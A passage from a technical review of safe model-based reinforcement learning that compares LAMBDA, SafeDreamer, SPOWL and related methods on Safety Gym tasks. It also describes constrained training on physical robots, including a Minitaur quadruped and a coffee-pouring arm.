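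Jayant and Bhatnagar tested MBPPO-Lagrangian on simulated goal tasks for Point and Car with eight seeds. It matched PPO-Lagrangian's reward in 450,000 steps instead of about 2 million, and had about 60% fewer violations by the time it converged. The robots received state descriptions that were chosen to make the model easier to learn and that a camera does not provide. Jayant and Bhatnagar had more difficulty with the four-legged Doggo. They explain that a cautious robot visits fewer kinds of situation, so the model learns less from the same number of steps.

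### Sampling five plausible models

Choosing a random network at each step averages over the ensemble's disagreement. If one network in five predicts a collision, the collision appears in only some rollouts, and the policy may learn to accept the risk for the reward. LAMBDA instead evaluates the policy separately in five complete models and uses the extreme results.

Training five image-based world models from scratch would take a lot of memory and computation. LAMBDA trains one and derives the others with SWAG, a method from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. During training, a network's weights keep moving with each batch of data. SWAG records their mean and how they vary, and treats the result as a normal distribution over plausible weights, an approximation to what statisticians call the posterior. It draws a new set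 of weights as

θ = θ_mean + Σ^(1/2) ε₁ / √2 + D ε₂ / √(2(K − 1))

where Σ holds the variance of each weight, D holds the last K deviations from the mean, and ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal noise. Maddox and colleagues designed SWAG for fixed datasets. A robot's dataset keeps growing, so LAMBDA uses a running average that gradually forgets old weights.

With these models, LAMBDA tries to solve

maximise over π: the highest J_r(π) in any model, subject to the highest J_c(π) in any model ≤ d

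Suppose a robot has three possible routes to its goal and a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Each cell gives the reward and cost that one model predicts.

| Model | Narrow gap | Long way round | Unexplored corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14, 12 | 11, 6 | 8, 10 |
| 2 | 17, 18 | 12, 8 | 9, 12 |
| 3 | 12, 31 | 10, 9 | 21, 9 |
| 4 | 15, 15 | 13, 7 | 7, 14 |
| 5 | 16, 14 | 11, 5 | 10, 11 |
| Average | 14.8, 18 | 11.4, 7 | 11, 11.2 |
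| Highest | 17, 31 | 13, 9 | 21, 14 |

An algorithm that uses the averages would send the robot through the gap, which has the best average reward and an average cost under the limit. LAMBDA rejects the gap because model 3 predicts a cost of 31. Of the two remaining routes, it prefers the corridor because one model predicts a reward of 21 there and none predicts a cost above 14. These two numbers come from different models, so LAMBDA plans with a combination of predictions that no single model makes. If the robot tries the corridor and finds it slow, the new data should make model 3 agree with the others, and the robot will then take the long way round. Being optimistic about reward encourages the robot to explore, but because LAMBDA is also pessimistic about cost, the robot avoids routes that any model predicts to be dangerous.

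The example compares whole routes, but LAMBDA takes the highest values separately for each starting state, from one rollout per model. This adds to the pessimism in two ways. First, the worst model can differ between states, so the average of the worst cases is at least as high as the cost under the single worst model. Second, each rollout is partly random. If five models agree exactly but their rollout results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of five independent results is on average 1.16σ too high. This bias is the reverse of the one in SAC-Lagrangian, whose actor favours actions with underestimated costs.

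For each update, LAMBDA takes 32 stored sequences of 50 states and uses each of its five models to imagine 15 steps from every state, for a total of 120,000 steps. It performs 100 updates per real episode. It feeds the two highest estimates into the augmented Lagrangian, so the multiplier λ, which starts at one millionth, depends on imagined costs and not directly on the costs the robot measured.

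### Results on six Safety Gym tasks

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA in simulation on six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds. The robot saw only 64 × 64-pixel colour images from its own point of view. The on-policy baselines received readings from a simulated distance sensor and trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on Doggo. In the table, returns are fractions of what PPO earned without a constraint, so 1 means no loss of reward compared with PPO.

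| Task | LAMBDA's training steps | LAMBDA's cost per episode | LAMBDA's return | PPO-Lagrangian's return | CPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 1 million | 11.2 | 1.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Point, reach goals (harder) | 1 million | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Car, reach goals | 1 million | 23.1 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 1.58 |
| Point, press buttons | 2 million | 21.7 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
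| Point, push a box | 2 million | 21.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.61 |
| Doggo, reach goals | 2 million | 11.4 | 5.40 | −0.89 | −0.72 |

After training, LAMBDA's average cost in test episodes was under the limit of 25 on all six tasks. However, its cost rate during training averaged 0.036, above the 0.025 that the limit allows. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the harder goal task and on Doggo, and CPO exceeded it on all six tasks.

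LAMBDA's relative return of 5.40 on Doggo is due as much to PPO's poor performance as to LAMBDA's own. Unconstrained PPO had a return of only about 1.1 on this task after 100 million steps, compared with 5.9 for LAMBDA. Without Doggo, LAMBDA's average relative return is 0.75, compared with 0.98 for CPO, which did not keep to the limit in practice. Still, LAMBDA learned to walk in a fiftieth of the steps, without joint-angle readings.

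LAMBDA's clear failure was on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. It stayed under the cost limit but rarely got the box there. As and colleagues suspected that the box hid the goal from the camera, so they made the box partly transparent to check. LAMBDA then solved the task safely. The baselines did not have this problem because their simulated sensor sees through objects. A real robot with a camera would have it whenever it carried or pushed something large.

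### What the ablations separate

When As and colleagues removed LAMBDA's safety penalty, the return hardly changed on the two easier goal tasks and the button task. The low return on the button task therefore has some cause other than the constraint.

As and colleagues also kept the world model but replaced the policy with a planner, which searched for the best sequence of actions at each step and rejected those it predicted to be unsafe. The planner did considerably worse. It had no critic, so it could not estimate outcomes beyond the end of its plan, and they believe it got lost when the goal was out of view. LAMBDA's policy had learned to turn on the spot until the goal appeared.

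The last ablation replaced the highest estimates with averages over the five models. The averaged version was generally less safe, earned less reward and failed on the button task. This supports using the disagreement between models, but because the ablation changed the reward and cost estimates together, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from pessimism about cost and how much from optimism about reward.

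None of these tests removed the imagined rollouts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence. Its algorithm, Safe SLAC, also trains a model to predict images, rewards and costs, but uses it only to turn images into a compact state. It then runs essentially SAC-Lagrangian on that state with recorded data. Hogewind and colleagues first set the multiplier from the cost critic, but the critic's bias prevented the robot from learning safe policies, so they switched to measured episode costs.

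On the same six tasks with three seeds, Safe SLAC achieved higher returns than LAMBDA on the two easier goal tasks. On the harder goal task, it needed about 40% more steps to reach LAMBDA's return but then kept improving, whereas LAMBDA had levelled off. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism, which leaves part of the allowed cost unused. The costs of 9 to 11 in the table fit that explanation. Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 too, and on Doggo it slightly exceeded the cost limit until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate.

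So a good summary of the images, together with a replay buffer, may account for much of LAMBDA's sample efficiency, but the algorithms differ in too many other ways for us to be sure. Safe SLAC also takes 60,000 random steps, or 20 minutes of motion at 50 steps a second, before its policy starts to learn.

### Robot time and computing time

As and colleagues estimate that a million steps would take about 30 minutes of motion for a physical Point robot, 60 minutes for Car and 167 minutes for Doggo. They multiply the number of steps by the time step of the physics simulation, which is 0.002 seconds for Point, 0.004 for Car and 0.01 for Doggo. Doggo trained for 2 million steps, so its total would be twice as long. These estimates are probably too low, because the simulator runs a random number of physics steps between observations. At the 50 steps a second assumed earlier, a million steps would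 take 5.6 hours.

Computation took longer than motion, at about 18 hours per million steps on a single Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Each update took about half a second, so a robot would wait at least 50 seconds after every episode for its 100 updates. Exchanging motion for computation is worthwhile on hardware because a robot can't collide with anything while it stands still. On one task, Safe SLAC trained for a million steps in 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same machine.

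### Hazards the model has never seen

Like CAL's safety margin, LAMBDA's pessimism fails where all the models make the same wrong prediction. If the robot has never touched a glass door, all five models may predict zero cost at the door. Their predictions of the reward on the other side may well differ, and LAMBDA will use the highest. This optimism about reward then steers the robot towards the door, a hazard that pessimism about cost can't detect.

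Sampling more models might not help, because SWAG's models are all variations on one trained network. Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG's normal distribution matches the shape of the posterior near that one solution. Five separately trained networks would be more likely to make different predictions about the door, though they could also all be wrong. Hafner and colleagues list overconfident predictions outside the training data among the main difficulties of planning with learned models.

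The first collision adds the missing example to the replay buffer, but the fuller the buffer is, the more slowly the model learns from it. With two environment steps per action, an episode adds about 500 records, and the 100 updates after it draw 160,000 records in total. If the buffer keeps everything, a single unsafe record from episode 20 is drawn about 16 times in those updates, while one from episode 1,000 is drawn only about once in three rounds of updates. Meanwhile, λ does not respond to the collision either, because it follows the imagined cost, so the robot may repeat the accident. An algorithm that sets λ from measured costs, as Safe SLAC does, would raise the penalty, although its critic would still have to learn where the danger is.

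As and colleagues leave safety during learning as an open problem. They suggest specifying in advance which states are costly, so that the model could learn about collisions entirely in imagination. For the glass door, the designer would have to state that touching glass is unsafe, and the model would still have to recognise glass and predict when the robot will reach it.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as LAMBDA, states that LAMBDA and similar methods do not ensure safety during learning, and that ensuring it without any prior knowledge is unrealistic. Its algorithm starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. It first explores where its model is most uncertain, using only policies that stay within the cost limit in every plausible model, and adds new policies to the safe set as the uncertainty shrinks. It pursues the reward only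 after this exploration.

They prove that, with high probability, this procedure keeps the expected cost within the limit throughout learning if the cost function is known and the cost changes gradually from one state to the next. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact breaks the second condition. A version for camera images had far fewer violations than earlier methods in simulation, but it replaces the theory's exact model with a neural network. The procedure also needs initial safe policies, which As, Sukhija and colleagues suggest getting from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. For physical systems, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends separate safeguards during both training and use, such as a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

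## SafeDreamer: planning ahead in the world model with a cost limit

LAMBDA uses its world model only for training. Once the robot moves, the policy chooses each action without simulating where it leads. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, also use the model while the robot acts. Before each action, a planner simulates hundreds of action sequences and discards those that the model predicts to be unsafe. SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a later version of the algorithm behind LAMBDA, and its world model also predicts images, rewards and costs. It has three variants:

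- OSRP (online safety-reward planning) plans before every action.
- OSRP-Lag also plans, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to rank the safe plans.
- BSRP-Lag (the B stands for background) trains a policy inside the model and doesn't plan while the robot moves.

### How the planner chooses an action

Both planning variants use the constrained cross-entropy method. Wen and Topcu, in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to search for whole policies. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version that searches for action sequences in a learned model, as SafeDreamer does. OSRP works as follows:

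1. For each of the next 15 actions, start with a normal distribution over possible motor commands, and draw 500 sequences.
2. Run every sequence through the world model and add up the predicted costs. For the reward, include a critic's estimate of what comes after the plan ends.
3. Discard the sequences whose predicted cost is over the limit.
4. Keep the sequences with the highest reward, called the elites, and set the mean and standard deviation of each distribution to theirs.
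5. After six such rounds, draw a sequence from the final distributions and execute its first action. Then plan again from the new state.

SafeDreamer repeats each action for four environment steps, so a plan covers 60 steps, or 1.2 seconds at 50 steps a second.

The cost limit d applies to a whole episode, so OSRP scales up the predicted cost of the plan:

(predicted cost over the plan / H) × L < d

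where H = 15 is the length of the plan and L is the length of the episode. If L is 1,000, a single unsafe step that the model considers certain scales up to 67 per episode, which is over even the usual limit of 25. Huang and colleagues set d to 2, so a plan can have a total predicted cost of at most 0.03. In practice, the planner rejects almost any sequence in which the model sees a real chance of a collision. They avoided a limit of zero on camera images because a learned cost model predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so no sequence might pass.

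### One round with six sequences

Suppose a robot is driving towards a pillar and its goal is behind the pillar. The planner draws six action sequences, keeps the best two, and needs at least two safe ones. The table gives the first steering command of each sequence, from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The last column is a longer-term estimate that includes the cost critic's prediction.

| Sequence | Steering | Reward | Cost over the plan | Scaled to an episode | Long-term cost |
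|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 40 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

D and E have the highest rewards but hit the pillar, so OSRP discards them. Of the four safe sequences, it keeps C and B. Their steering commands have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the next round samples only moderate left turns.

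OSRP-Lag also discards D and E, but it ranks the others by reward minus λ times long-term cost. With λ = 0.1, C's score falls from 1.8 to 0.9 because C leads into a cluster of hazards that the robot would reach after the plan ends. B scores 1.48 and A scores 0.99, so they become the elites and the robot turns more sharply.

Now suppose a moving obstacle closes in, and the costs of A to F rise to 0.25, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10. No sequence is under 0.03. When there are too few safe sequences, the planner ignores reward and keeps those with the lowest cost, here F and A. The robot then follows the least dangerous plan the search can find, rather than stopping automatically.

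This example also shows a weakness of averaging. F turns right and A turns left, so their mean steering command is −0.05, which is almost straight at the pillar. Their standard deviation of 0.75 keeps the next samples spread out, so later rounds can still settle on one side. But OSRP's final sequence is a new draw that it hasn't run through the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) adds a check to similar planners, so that they simulate the mean sequence first and use the best sampled sequence if the mean is unsafe.

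### Why the planner needs two cost estimates

The sum of predicted costs covers only the next 1.2 seconds. By the time a hazard falls within that window, the robot may already be moving too fast to avoid it. The cost critic estimates costs beyond the window, but it is prone to the errors described earlier.

Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were exact. The planner had no critic and struggled to stay safe when the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short planning horizon, although sampling only 150 action sequences per round may also have contributed.

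OSRP-Lag uses the short-term sum to decide which plans are allowed and the critic's estimate only to rank them. A critic that underestimates cost therefore can't cause a plan with a predicted collision to be allowed, and one that overestimates cost can't rule out every plan. The multiplier λ follows a PID rule based on measured episode costs, so real collisions raise it, but Huang and colleagues cap it at 0.1. With their proportional gain of 0.1, an episode with a cost of 3 already takes λ to the cap, so it works almost like an on/off switch.

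Both estimates are wrong if the model fails to predict a hazard. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) reduces this risk by accounting for uncertainty in the model and judging each action sequence by its highest predicted cost. SafeDreamer plans with a single model and lacks this safeguard.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, compared the two estimates as filters, using a different world model and plans of only three steps. With the short-term sum, reward rose quickly, partly because the model had been trained on few unsafe steps early on and underestimated the cost. Keeping the robot safe required very low limits, which reduced the reward. They calculate that a limit of 1 per plan could allow about 70 violations in an episode of 200 decisions.

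With the critic included, the robot made little progress at first. The early policy was unsafe, so the critic predicted a high cost for nearly every plan, and progress stayed slow until the estimates fell below the limit. Low limits stopped learning almost entirely, while higher ones sharply increased violations.

### Training a policy instead of planning

BSRP-Lag moves computation from run time to training. As in LAMBDA, the policy learns from imagined rollouts of 15 steps, and an augmented Lagrangian sets the penalty from imagined costs. To choose each action, the robot only has to encode its camera image and run the policy once.

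Unlike LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag doesn't compare several plausible models. Its improvements come largely from DreamerV3, including a way of handling costs of very different sizes. The critics learn a compressed version of each value x:

sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

This logarithmic scaling turns a cost of 1 into 0.7 and a cost of 100 into 4.6, so a rare severe accident doesn't dominate training. The critic also predicts probabilities over a range of values instead of a single number.

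### Results on five camera tasks

Huang and colleagues trained SafeDreamer on five simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 2 million steps, with five runs per task. The Point robot had to reach goals at two difficulty levels, push a box and press buttons, and the Car robot had to reach goals. The robots received 64 × 64-pixel images from a front and a rear camera.

BSRP-Lag ended with a cost near zero. It earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On Point's easier goal task and the box task, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3.

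The 94.3% refers to test episodes after training, not to violations during it. Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2 instead of its original 25 and repeated each action four times instead of twice. The lower limit makes the comparison fairer, but LAMBDA's other settings may not suit it. The robots start in a safe area, so they could achieve zero cost by standing still. SafeDreamer's result is impressive because it kept earning reward.

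Planning and the trained policy had different strengths:

- On the button task, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues suggest that planning helped it predict where the moving obstacles would go.
- On the box task, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The planners had difficulty finding this trick, perhaps because they could test only a limited number of short sequences.
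- On the harder goal task, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP because its ranking included the cost critic.

BSRP-Lag also did well on three simulated driving tasks. In one, where the cost counted wheel skids, it averaged a cost of 0.04, compared with 580 for unconstrained DreamerV3, and lost less than 2% of the reward. On a Formula One track, it cut the cost from 56 to 0.4 but lost about a fifth of the reward. In road traffic, after 4 million training steps, it reached its destination in all ten test runs, but on the same road used for training.

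### What the model has to represent

The ablations suggest that safety depends heavily on how much detail the world model retains. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct images, the reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. Reconstruction probably helps because it trains the model to represent a hazard even on steps without a cost.

A larger random part of the model's state also reduced cost more on the harder goal task. Giving unsafe steps more weight, as LAMBDA does, seemed to help as well, but Huang and colleagues recommend tuning this weight for each environment. Lowering the cost limit brought the final cost closer to zero but tended to reduce reward.

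Latyshev and colleagues got a different result with numerical sensor readings. Their model predicts rewards, costs and future states but doesn't reconstruct its input. Adding reconstruction lowered the reward and didn't make the robot safer. The results may differ because their sensor readings already contain the distances to nearby hazards, which a camera-based model has to infer.

### Computing time for each decision

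OSRP simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds, so it makes 45,000 model predictions per decision. At 50 environment steps a second and four steps per action, it has 80 milliseconds to make them. Huang and colleagues call planning time-consuming and offer BSRP-Lag for uses that need fast responses, but they don't report how long each decision takes. They tested SafeDreamer only in simulation, which can pause while OSRP plans.

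Younger timed a similar search at 30 milliseconds per decision, using six rounds of 512 ten-step sequences on part of an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. That would fit into 80 milliseconds but not into the 20 milliseconds available if the robot chose a new action at every step. SafeDreamer would probably need longer on the same hardware, because it uses longer plans and a larger model that also has to process images.

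Using a faster processor to evaluate more sequences might not make the robot safer. Younger increased the number of sequences 128-fold, and each decision then took about 0.7 seconds. On Point's easier goal task, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 18% to 26% for the cross-entropy planner and from 23% to 24% for a related sampling method. On the harder task, the share hardly changed. The experiments used a model trained only on recorded data, and each episode ended at the first violation.

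For every planner, at least 93% of these violations came within ten steps after the model had marked a plan as unsafe. The model usually predicted the danger, but by then the planner couldn't find a safe way out. When a sampling planner finds no safe plan, it can't distinguish between there being none and having drawn too few sequences. Younger's own planner refines a sampled plan by optimisation and can often detect that there is no safe plan nearby, but it took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per decision. In the main comparison, it had violations in 21% of episodes, against 25% for the sampling planners, but the difference was not statistically significant.

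A larger safety margin helps only where the robot has room to keep it. On the easier goal task, requiring 0.5 metres of clearance reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7% for Younger's planner. On the harder task, with more obstacles, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres reduced that share from 37% to 13%, but 0.5 metres raised it to 43%. The sampling planners followed the same pattern. When hardly any plans meet the requirement, the robot uses its fallback more often, so the choice of fallback matters.

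The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report the planning horizon, the time available per decision and what the robot does when no plan is safe. Otherwise, a planner can appear safer just because it often stops.

### SPOWL: planning only when it improves on the policy

Latyshev and colleagues designed SPOWL to avoid choosing a fixed cost limit for each plan. It trains a cautious policy with an augmented Lagrangian and uses that policy to set the planner's limit.

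At each decision, SPOWL simulates several action sequences with the policy and calculates their average reward and cost. It then looks for sequences with at least that much reward and at most that much cost. If the policy's sequences average a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 6, a sequence with a reward of 2 and a cost of 5 qualifies, although a fixed cost limit of 2 would exclude it. If no sequence qualifies, SPOWL uses the policy's own sequences.

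After planning, SafeDreamer uses its critics to compare the planned action with the policy's action. The robot executes the planned action only if its predicted reward is no lower and its predicted cost is no higher. In the experiments, more than 60% of actions came from the planner.

This avoids the standstill that a strict limit can cause early in training. But a plan that improves on an unsafe policy can still be unsafe, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur before a good policy emerges. SPOWL also relies on its cost critics more than OSRP does. It averages the predictions of five critics when computing training targets. Using the lowest prediction led to dangerous violations, while using the highest made the robot perform worse.

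They compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer in simulation after 5 million steps, using numerical sensor readings. Each cell gives reward and cost per episode.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 26.9, 1.5 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Point, reach goals (harder) | 13.7, 4.8 | 5.2, 0 |
| Point, push a box | 18.7, 1.8 | 12.5, 7.3 |
| Point, press buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3, 1.0 | 6.6, 0 |
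| Doggo, reach goals | 19.0, 0.3 | 1.1, 0 |
| Ant, reach goals | 38.9, 2.0 | 0.2, 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward on every task, but SafeDreamer had a lower final cost on five of the seven. On the button task and with the two four-legged robots, Doggo and Ant, SafeDreamer was safe mainly because it made almost no progress on the task. With Ant, it couldn't begin collecting data because the software requires episodes longer than 16 steps, and Ant's can end sooner.

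SPOWL also traded reward for safety. On the button task, it earned less than a third of the reward of TD-MPC2, the unconstrained algorithm that supplies its world model. SPOWL doesn't yet work with camera images.

### How well SafeDreamer's results hold up

SafeDreamer did much better when *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) tested its planning version on camera images. After only 500,000 steps, it averaged a reward of 12.9 and a cost of 1.8 over five simulated tasks. PPO-Lagrangian averaged a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 27.7 after 10 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian's cost is higher partly because its limit is usually set at 25, but that doesn't explain how SafeDreamer earned more reward with a twentieth of the data.

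On Point's easier goal task, SafeDreamer earned 20.1 in these tests but 12.0 in the tests by Latyshev and colleagues, after ten times as many steps. The type of input may explain part of the gap. When Huang and colleagues ran their own tests with numerical readings, they changed the sensor data to make the model easier to learn, so SafeDreamer may not work as well with standard readings.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares one author with SafeDreamer, confirmed that LAMBDA can earn high rewards on camera tasks without becoming safe. PIGDreamer extends SafeDreamer by giving the critics and a second world model the simulator's full state during training. After 4 million steps, it earned more reward than SafeDreamer with nearly zero safety cost, but training took 28% longer.

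They also argue that an agent with only partial observations underestimates risk. Their proof treats cost as a quantity to maximise, like reward, so it doesn't show that the claim holds for an agent that tries to minimise cost.

*RECREG* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a similar method, DreamerV3 with an augmented Lagrangian. The method reduced the violation rate by about 80% compared with unconstrained DreamerV3, but 1.1% of steps were still unsafe on Point's easier goal task and 3.4% on the harder one. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to DreamerV3 therefore doesn't by itself bring the cost close to zero.

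## What has been trained directly on physical robots

Very few robots have learned with a Lagrangian constraint on hardware from the start of training. Two documented cases used SAC, one to train a small quadruped with a limit on how far it could tilt and the other to train an arm to pour coffee. Other robots have learned to walk in less time without a constraint, so training time alone is weak evidence of what a constraint adds.

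### The unconstrained reference point

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used plain SAC to teach a Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk. It learned from scratch, without a simulator, in 160,000 steps, which took about 400 episodes and two hours. At 50 steps a second, 160,000 steps are 53 minutes of motion, so the robot was idle for more than half of the two hours. A person had to reset it whenever it fell or ran out of floor.

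Episodes could last up to 500 steps but averaged about 400, so at least 80 episodes must have ended early. The paper doesn't report how many of those ended in a fall.

The robot had no cost limit, but its reward included fixed penalties for leaning sideways and for folding the front legs under the body, two common ways of failing. As further precautions, Haarnoja and colleagues made the motors compliant and smoothed the robot's actions for the first 50 episodes. They named the dependence on manual resets and the lack of a safety layer that would allow larger robots to learn this way as two critical remaining problems.

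### A tilt limit with a learned multiplier

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, worked on both problems with a 7-kilogram Minitaur. Their safety signal is the margin that remains before the body tilts too far:

f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

Pitch is forward or backward tilt, and roll is sideways tilt. The constraint requires the average of f to be at least zero, which amounts to a CMDP with cost −f and a cost limit of zero. Because f changes with every small tilt, the safety critic can learn from ordinary steps before the robot ever falls. This probably made the problem much easier than one with rare collision signals, which caused problems for CAL and COX-Q.

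The algorithm is an early form of SAC-Lagrangian. It updates the multiplier λ using the measured margin f instead of a critic's estimate, so a biased critic can't push λ to the wrong value. But it averages f over the whole replay buffer, so λ responds slowly when the current policy becomes less safe. Averaging can also hide a brief fall. A robot that is level for nine steps and pitched at 60° on the tenth has an average margin of 9°, which satisfies the constraint.

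The robot took about 50 control steps a second, and the algorithm made two gradient steps for each one. The robot learned separate policies for walking forwards and backwards on each of three surfaces.

| Surface | Training area | Steps | Elapsed time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 × 2 m | about 60,000 per policy | 1.5 hours | none in two runs, 2 in a third |
| Foam mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 200,000 | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
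| Rubber doormats | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 150,000 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

On the mattress, the robot had to lift its feet higher, and on the doormats it learned to shake a leg free when a foot got stuck in a crevice. Both surfaces would be hard to simulate accurately, which is a good reason to train on them directly. In another experiment, on flat ground, the robot learned to walk in both directions and turn both ways, using 320,000 steps in total.

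### What the scheduler, the updates and the constraint contributed

Ha and colleagues reduced the number of manual resets from the hundreds that the earlier Minitaur needed, mainly by scheduling which direction the robot practises rather than by making it safer. Before each episode, their scheduler checks where the robot is and picks the direction that leads back towards the centre of the training area, so the robot practises walking backwards if the centre is behind it. In simulation, the scheduler cut the number of times the robot left the area to 5–10% of the number with a single task. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the mattress and doormats largely to the smaller training areas.

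The robot also had a hand-designed controller for standing up after a fall, so a run without manual resets can still contain many falls. The paper doesn't report how many times the real robot fell, but the elapsed time gives a rough upper bound. On flat ground, two policies with 60,000 steps each add up to 40 minutes of motion, which leaves 50 minutes for everything else. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, so the robot can't have fallen more than about 250 times.

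Ha and colleagues credit a different change, updating the networks after every step, for the reduction from 160,000 to 60,000 steps per policy. The earlier system trained on a separate computer and received new data only at the end of an episode.

This leaves falls as the outcome the constraint was meant to reduce. Each direction had its own policy, critics, replay buffer and multiplier, because sharing data or network weights between directions had brought no clear benefit. Training for each new direction therefore started with no record of earlier falls, so the total number of falls probably grows with the number of skills.

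### Falls counted in simulation

Ha and colleagues measured the effect of the constraint in simulation, training a Minitaur with five random seeds per method. With the learned multiplier, the robot fell about 40 times before it learned a successful policy. Without a safety term, it fell more than 100 times. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 did better than the learned multiplier, with fewer than 40 falls, but a weight of 100 limited the reward.

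A designer who already knew the right fixed weight would not need a learned multiplier on this task, but finding that weight is difficult. Trying a weight of zero first on the physical robot would cause more than 100 falls in that run alone. Even a perfect fixed weight could prevent at most 40 falls in each later run compared with the learned multiplier, so the designer would need at least three more runs to make up for that one test. Searching for the weight makes sense if a simulator is accurate enough to do it there, or if many identical robots will use the result. For a single robot on a new surface, the learned multiplier is more practical.

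This comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than the hardware results do, because both versions use SAC. But it covers one simulated robot, and nobody has repeated the comparison on hardware, so the 60% reduction in falls is still a prediction for the real Minitaur.

### Meta SAC-Lag and the coffee-pouring arm

A learned λ still leaves the designer to choose the cost limit. Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024), in *Meta SAC-Lag*, let the algorithm adjust that too. An episode ends at the first violation, and the cost critic estimates the probability of a violation, with later ones discounted:

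Q_c(s, a) = c + γ_c (1 − c) Q_c(s′, a′)

The limit on this value is a threshold ε, which starts at 1. The discounted probability can't exceed 1, so until ε drops, the constraint is always satisfied and λ can only fall. The policy is still penalized because λ starts high, between 10 and 1,000 in the simulated tasks.

Each training iteration has two stages. The algorithm first updates λ and the policy using the current ε. It then takes a new batch of stored states and calculates how a slightly different ε would have changed the updated policy. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, works out the resulting gradient. If we ignore the small difference between the old and the updated policy, it is

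change in ε ∝ λ |∇Q_c|² − ∇Q_c · ∇Q_r

where the gradients show how the predicted cost and reward change with the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, and that increasing it raises the predicted cost by 1 and the predicted reward by 3. With λ = 2 the result is 2 − 3 = −1, so the threshold tightens. With λ = 5 it is 5 − 3 = 2, so the threshold loosens. In other words, ε falls when the reward pulls the policy towards danger more strongly than the penalty holds it back.

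This saves tuning, but the limit now results from the balance between reward and penalty, whereas in a standard CMDP the designer sets it according to how much risk they accept. It could settle at a level the designer would have rejected.

The method has other features that suit a robot with rare accidents. It keeps violations in a second buffer, so that the more common safe transitions don't dilute them, and uses the higher of two cost predictions in its training targets. It also takes safety into account when tuning the entropy temperature, which made the robot's actions less random as training went on in most simulated tasks.

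However, with a discount factor γ_c of 0.6, the cost critic gives a violation that is certain to happen in five steps only 8% of the weight of an immediate one. That may be too little warning for a robot that needs time to brake.

Honari and colleagues compared Meta SAC-Lag with SAC-Lagrangian on five simulated tasks, after tuning SAC-Lagrangian's fixed threshold for each task. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation.

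| Task | SAC-Lagrangian | Meta SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 42% | 49% |
| Mobile arm closing a drawer | 69% | 20% |
| Car circling between walls | 10% | 31% |
| Arm pushing a box without toppling it | 66% | 0.4% |
| Hand rotating an egg | 21% | 11% |

Automatic tuning reduced violations on three tasks and increased them on two. On the car task, the rate tripled.

They then trained the method on a Kinova Gen3 robot arm, which had to carry a mug of coffee to another cup and pour. The policy set the mug's speed in three directions and its tilting speed. The reward depended on the distance to the cup and, within 5 centimetres of it, on the angle of the mug. Collisions and spills counted as violations. The reward had no term for smooth motion, but the arm still had to learn to move smoothly because jerky movements spill coffee.

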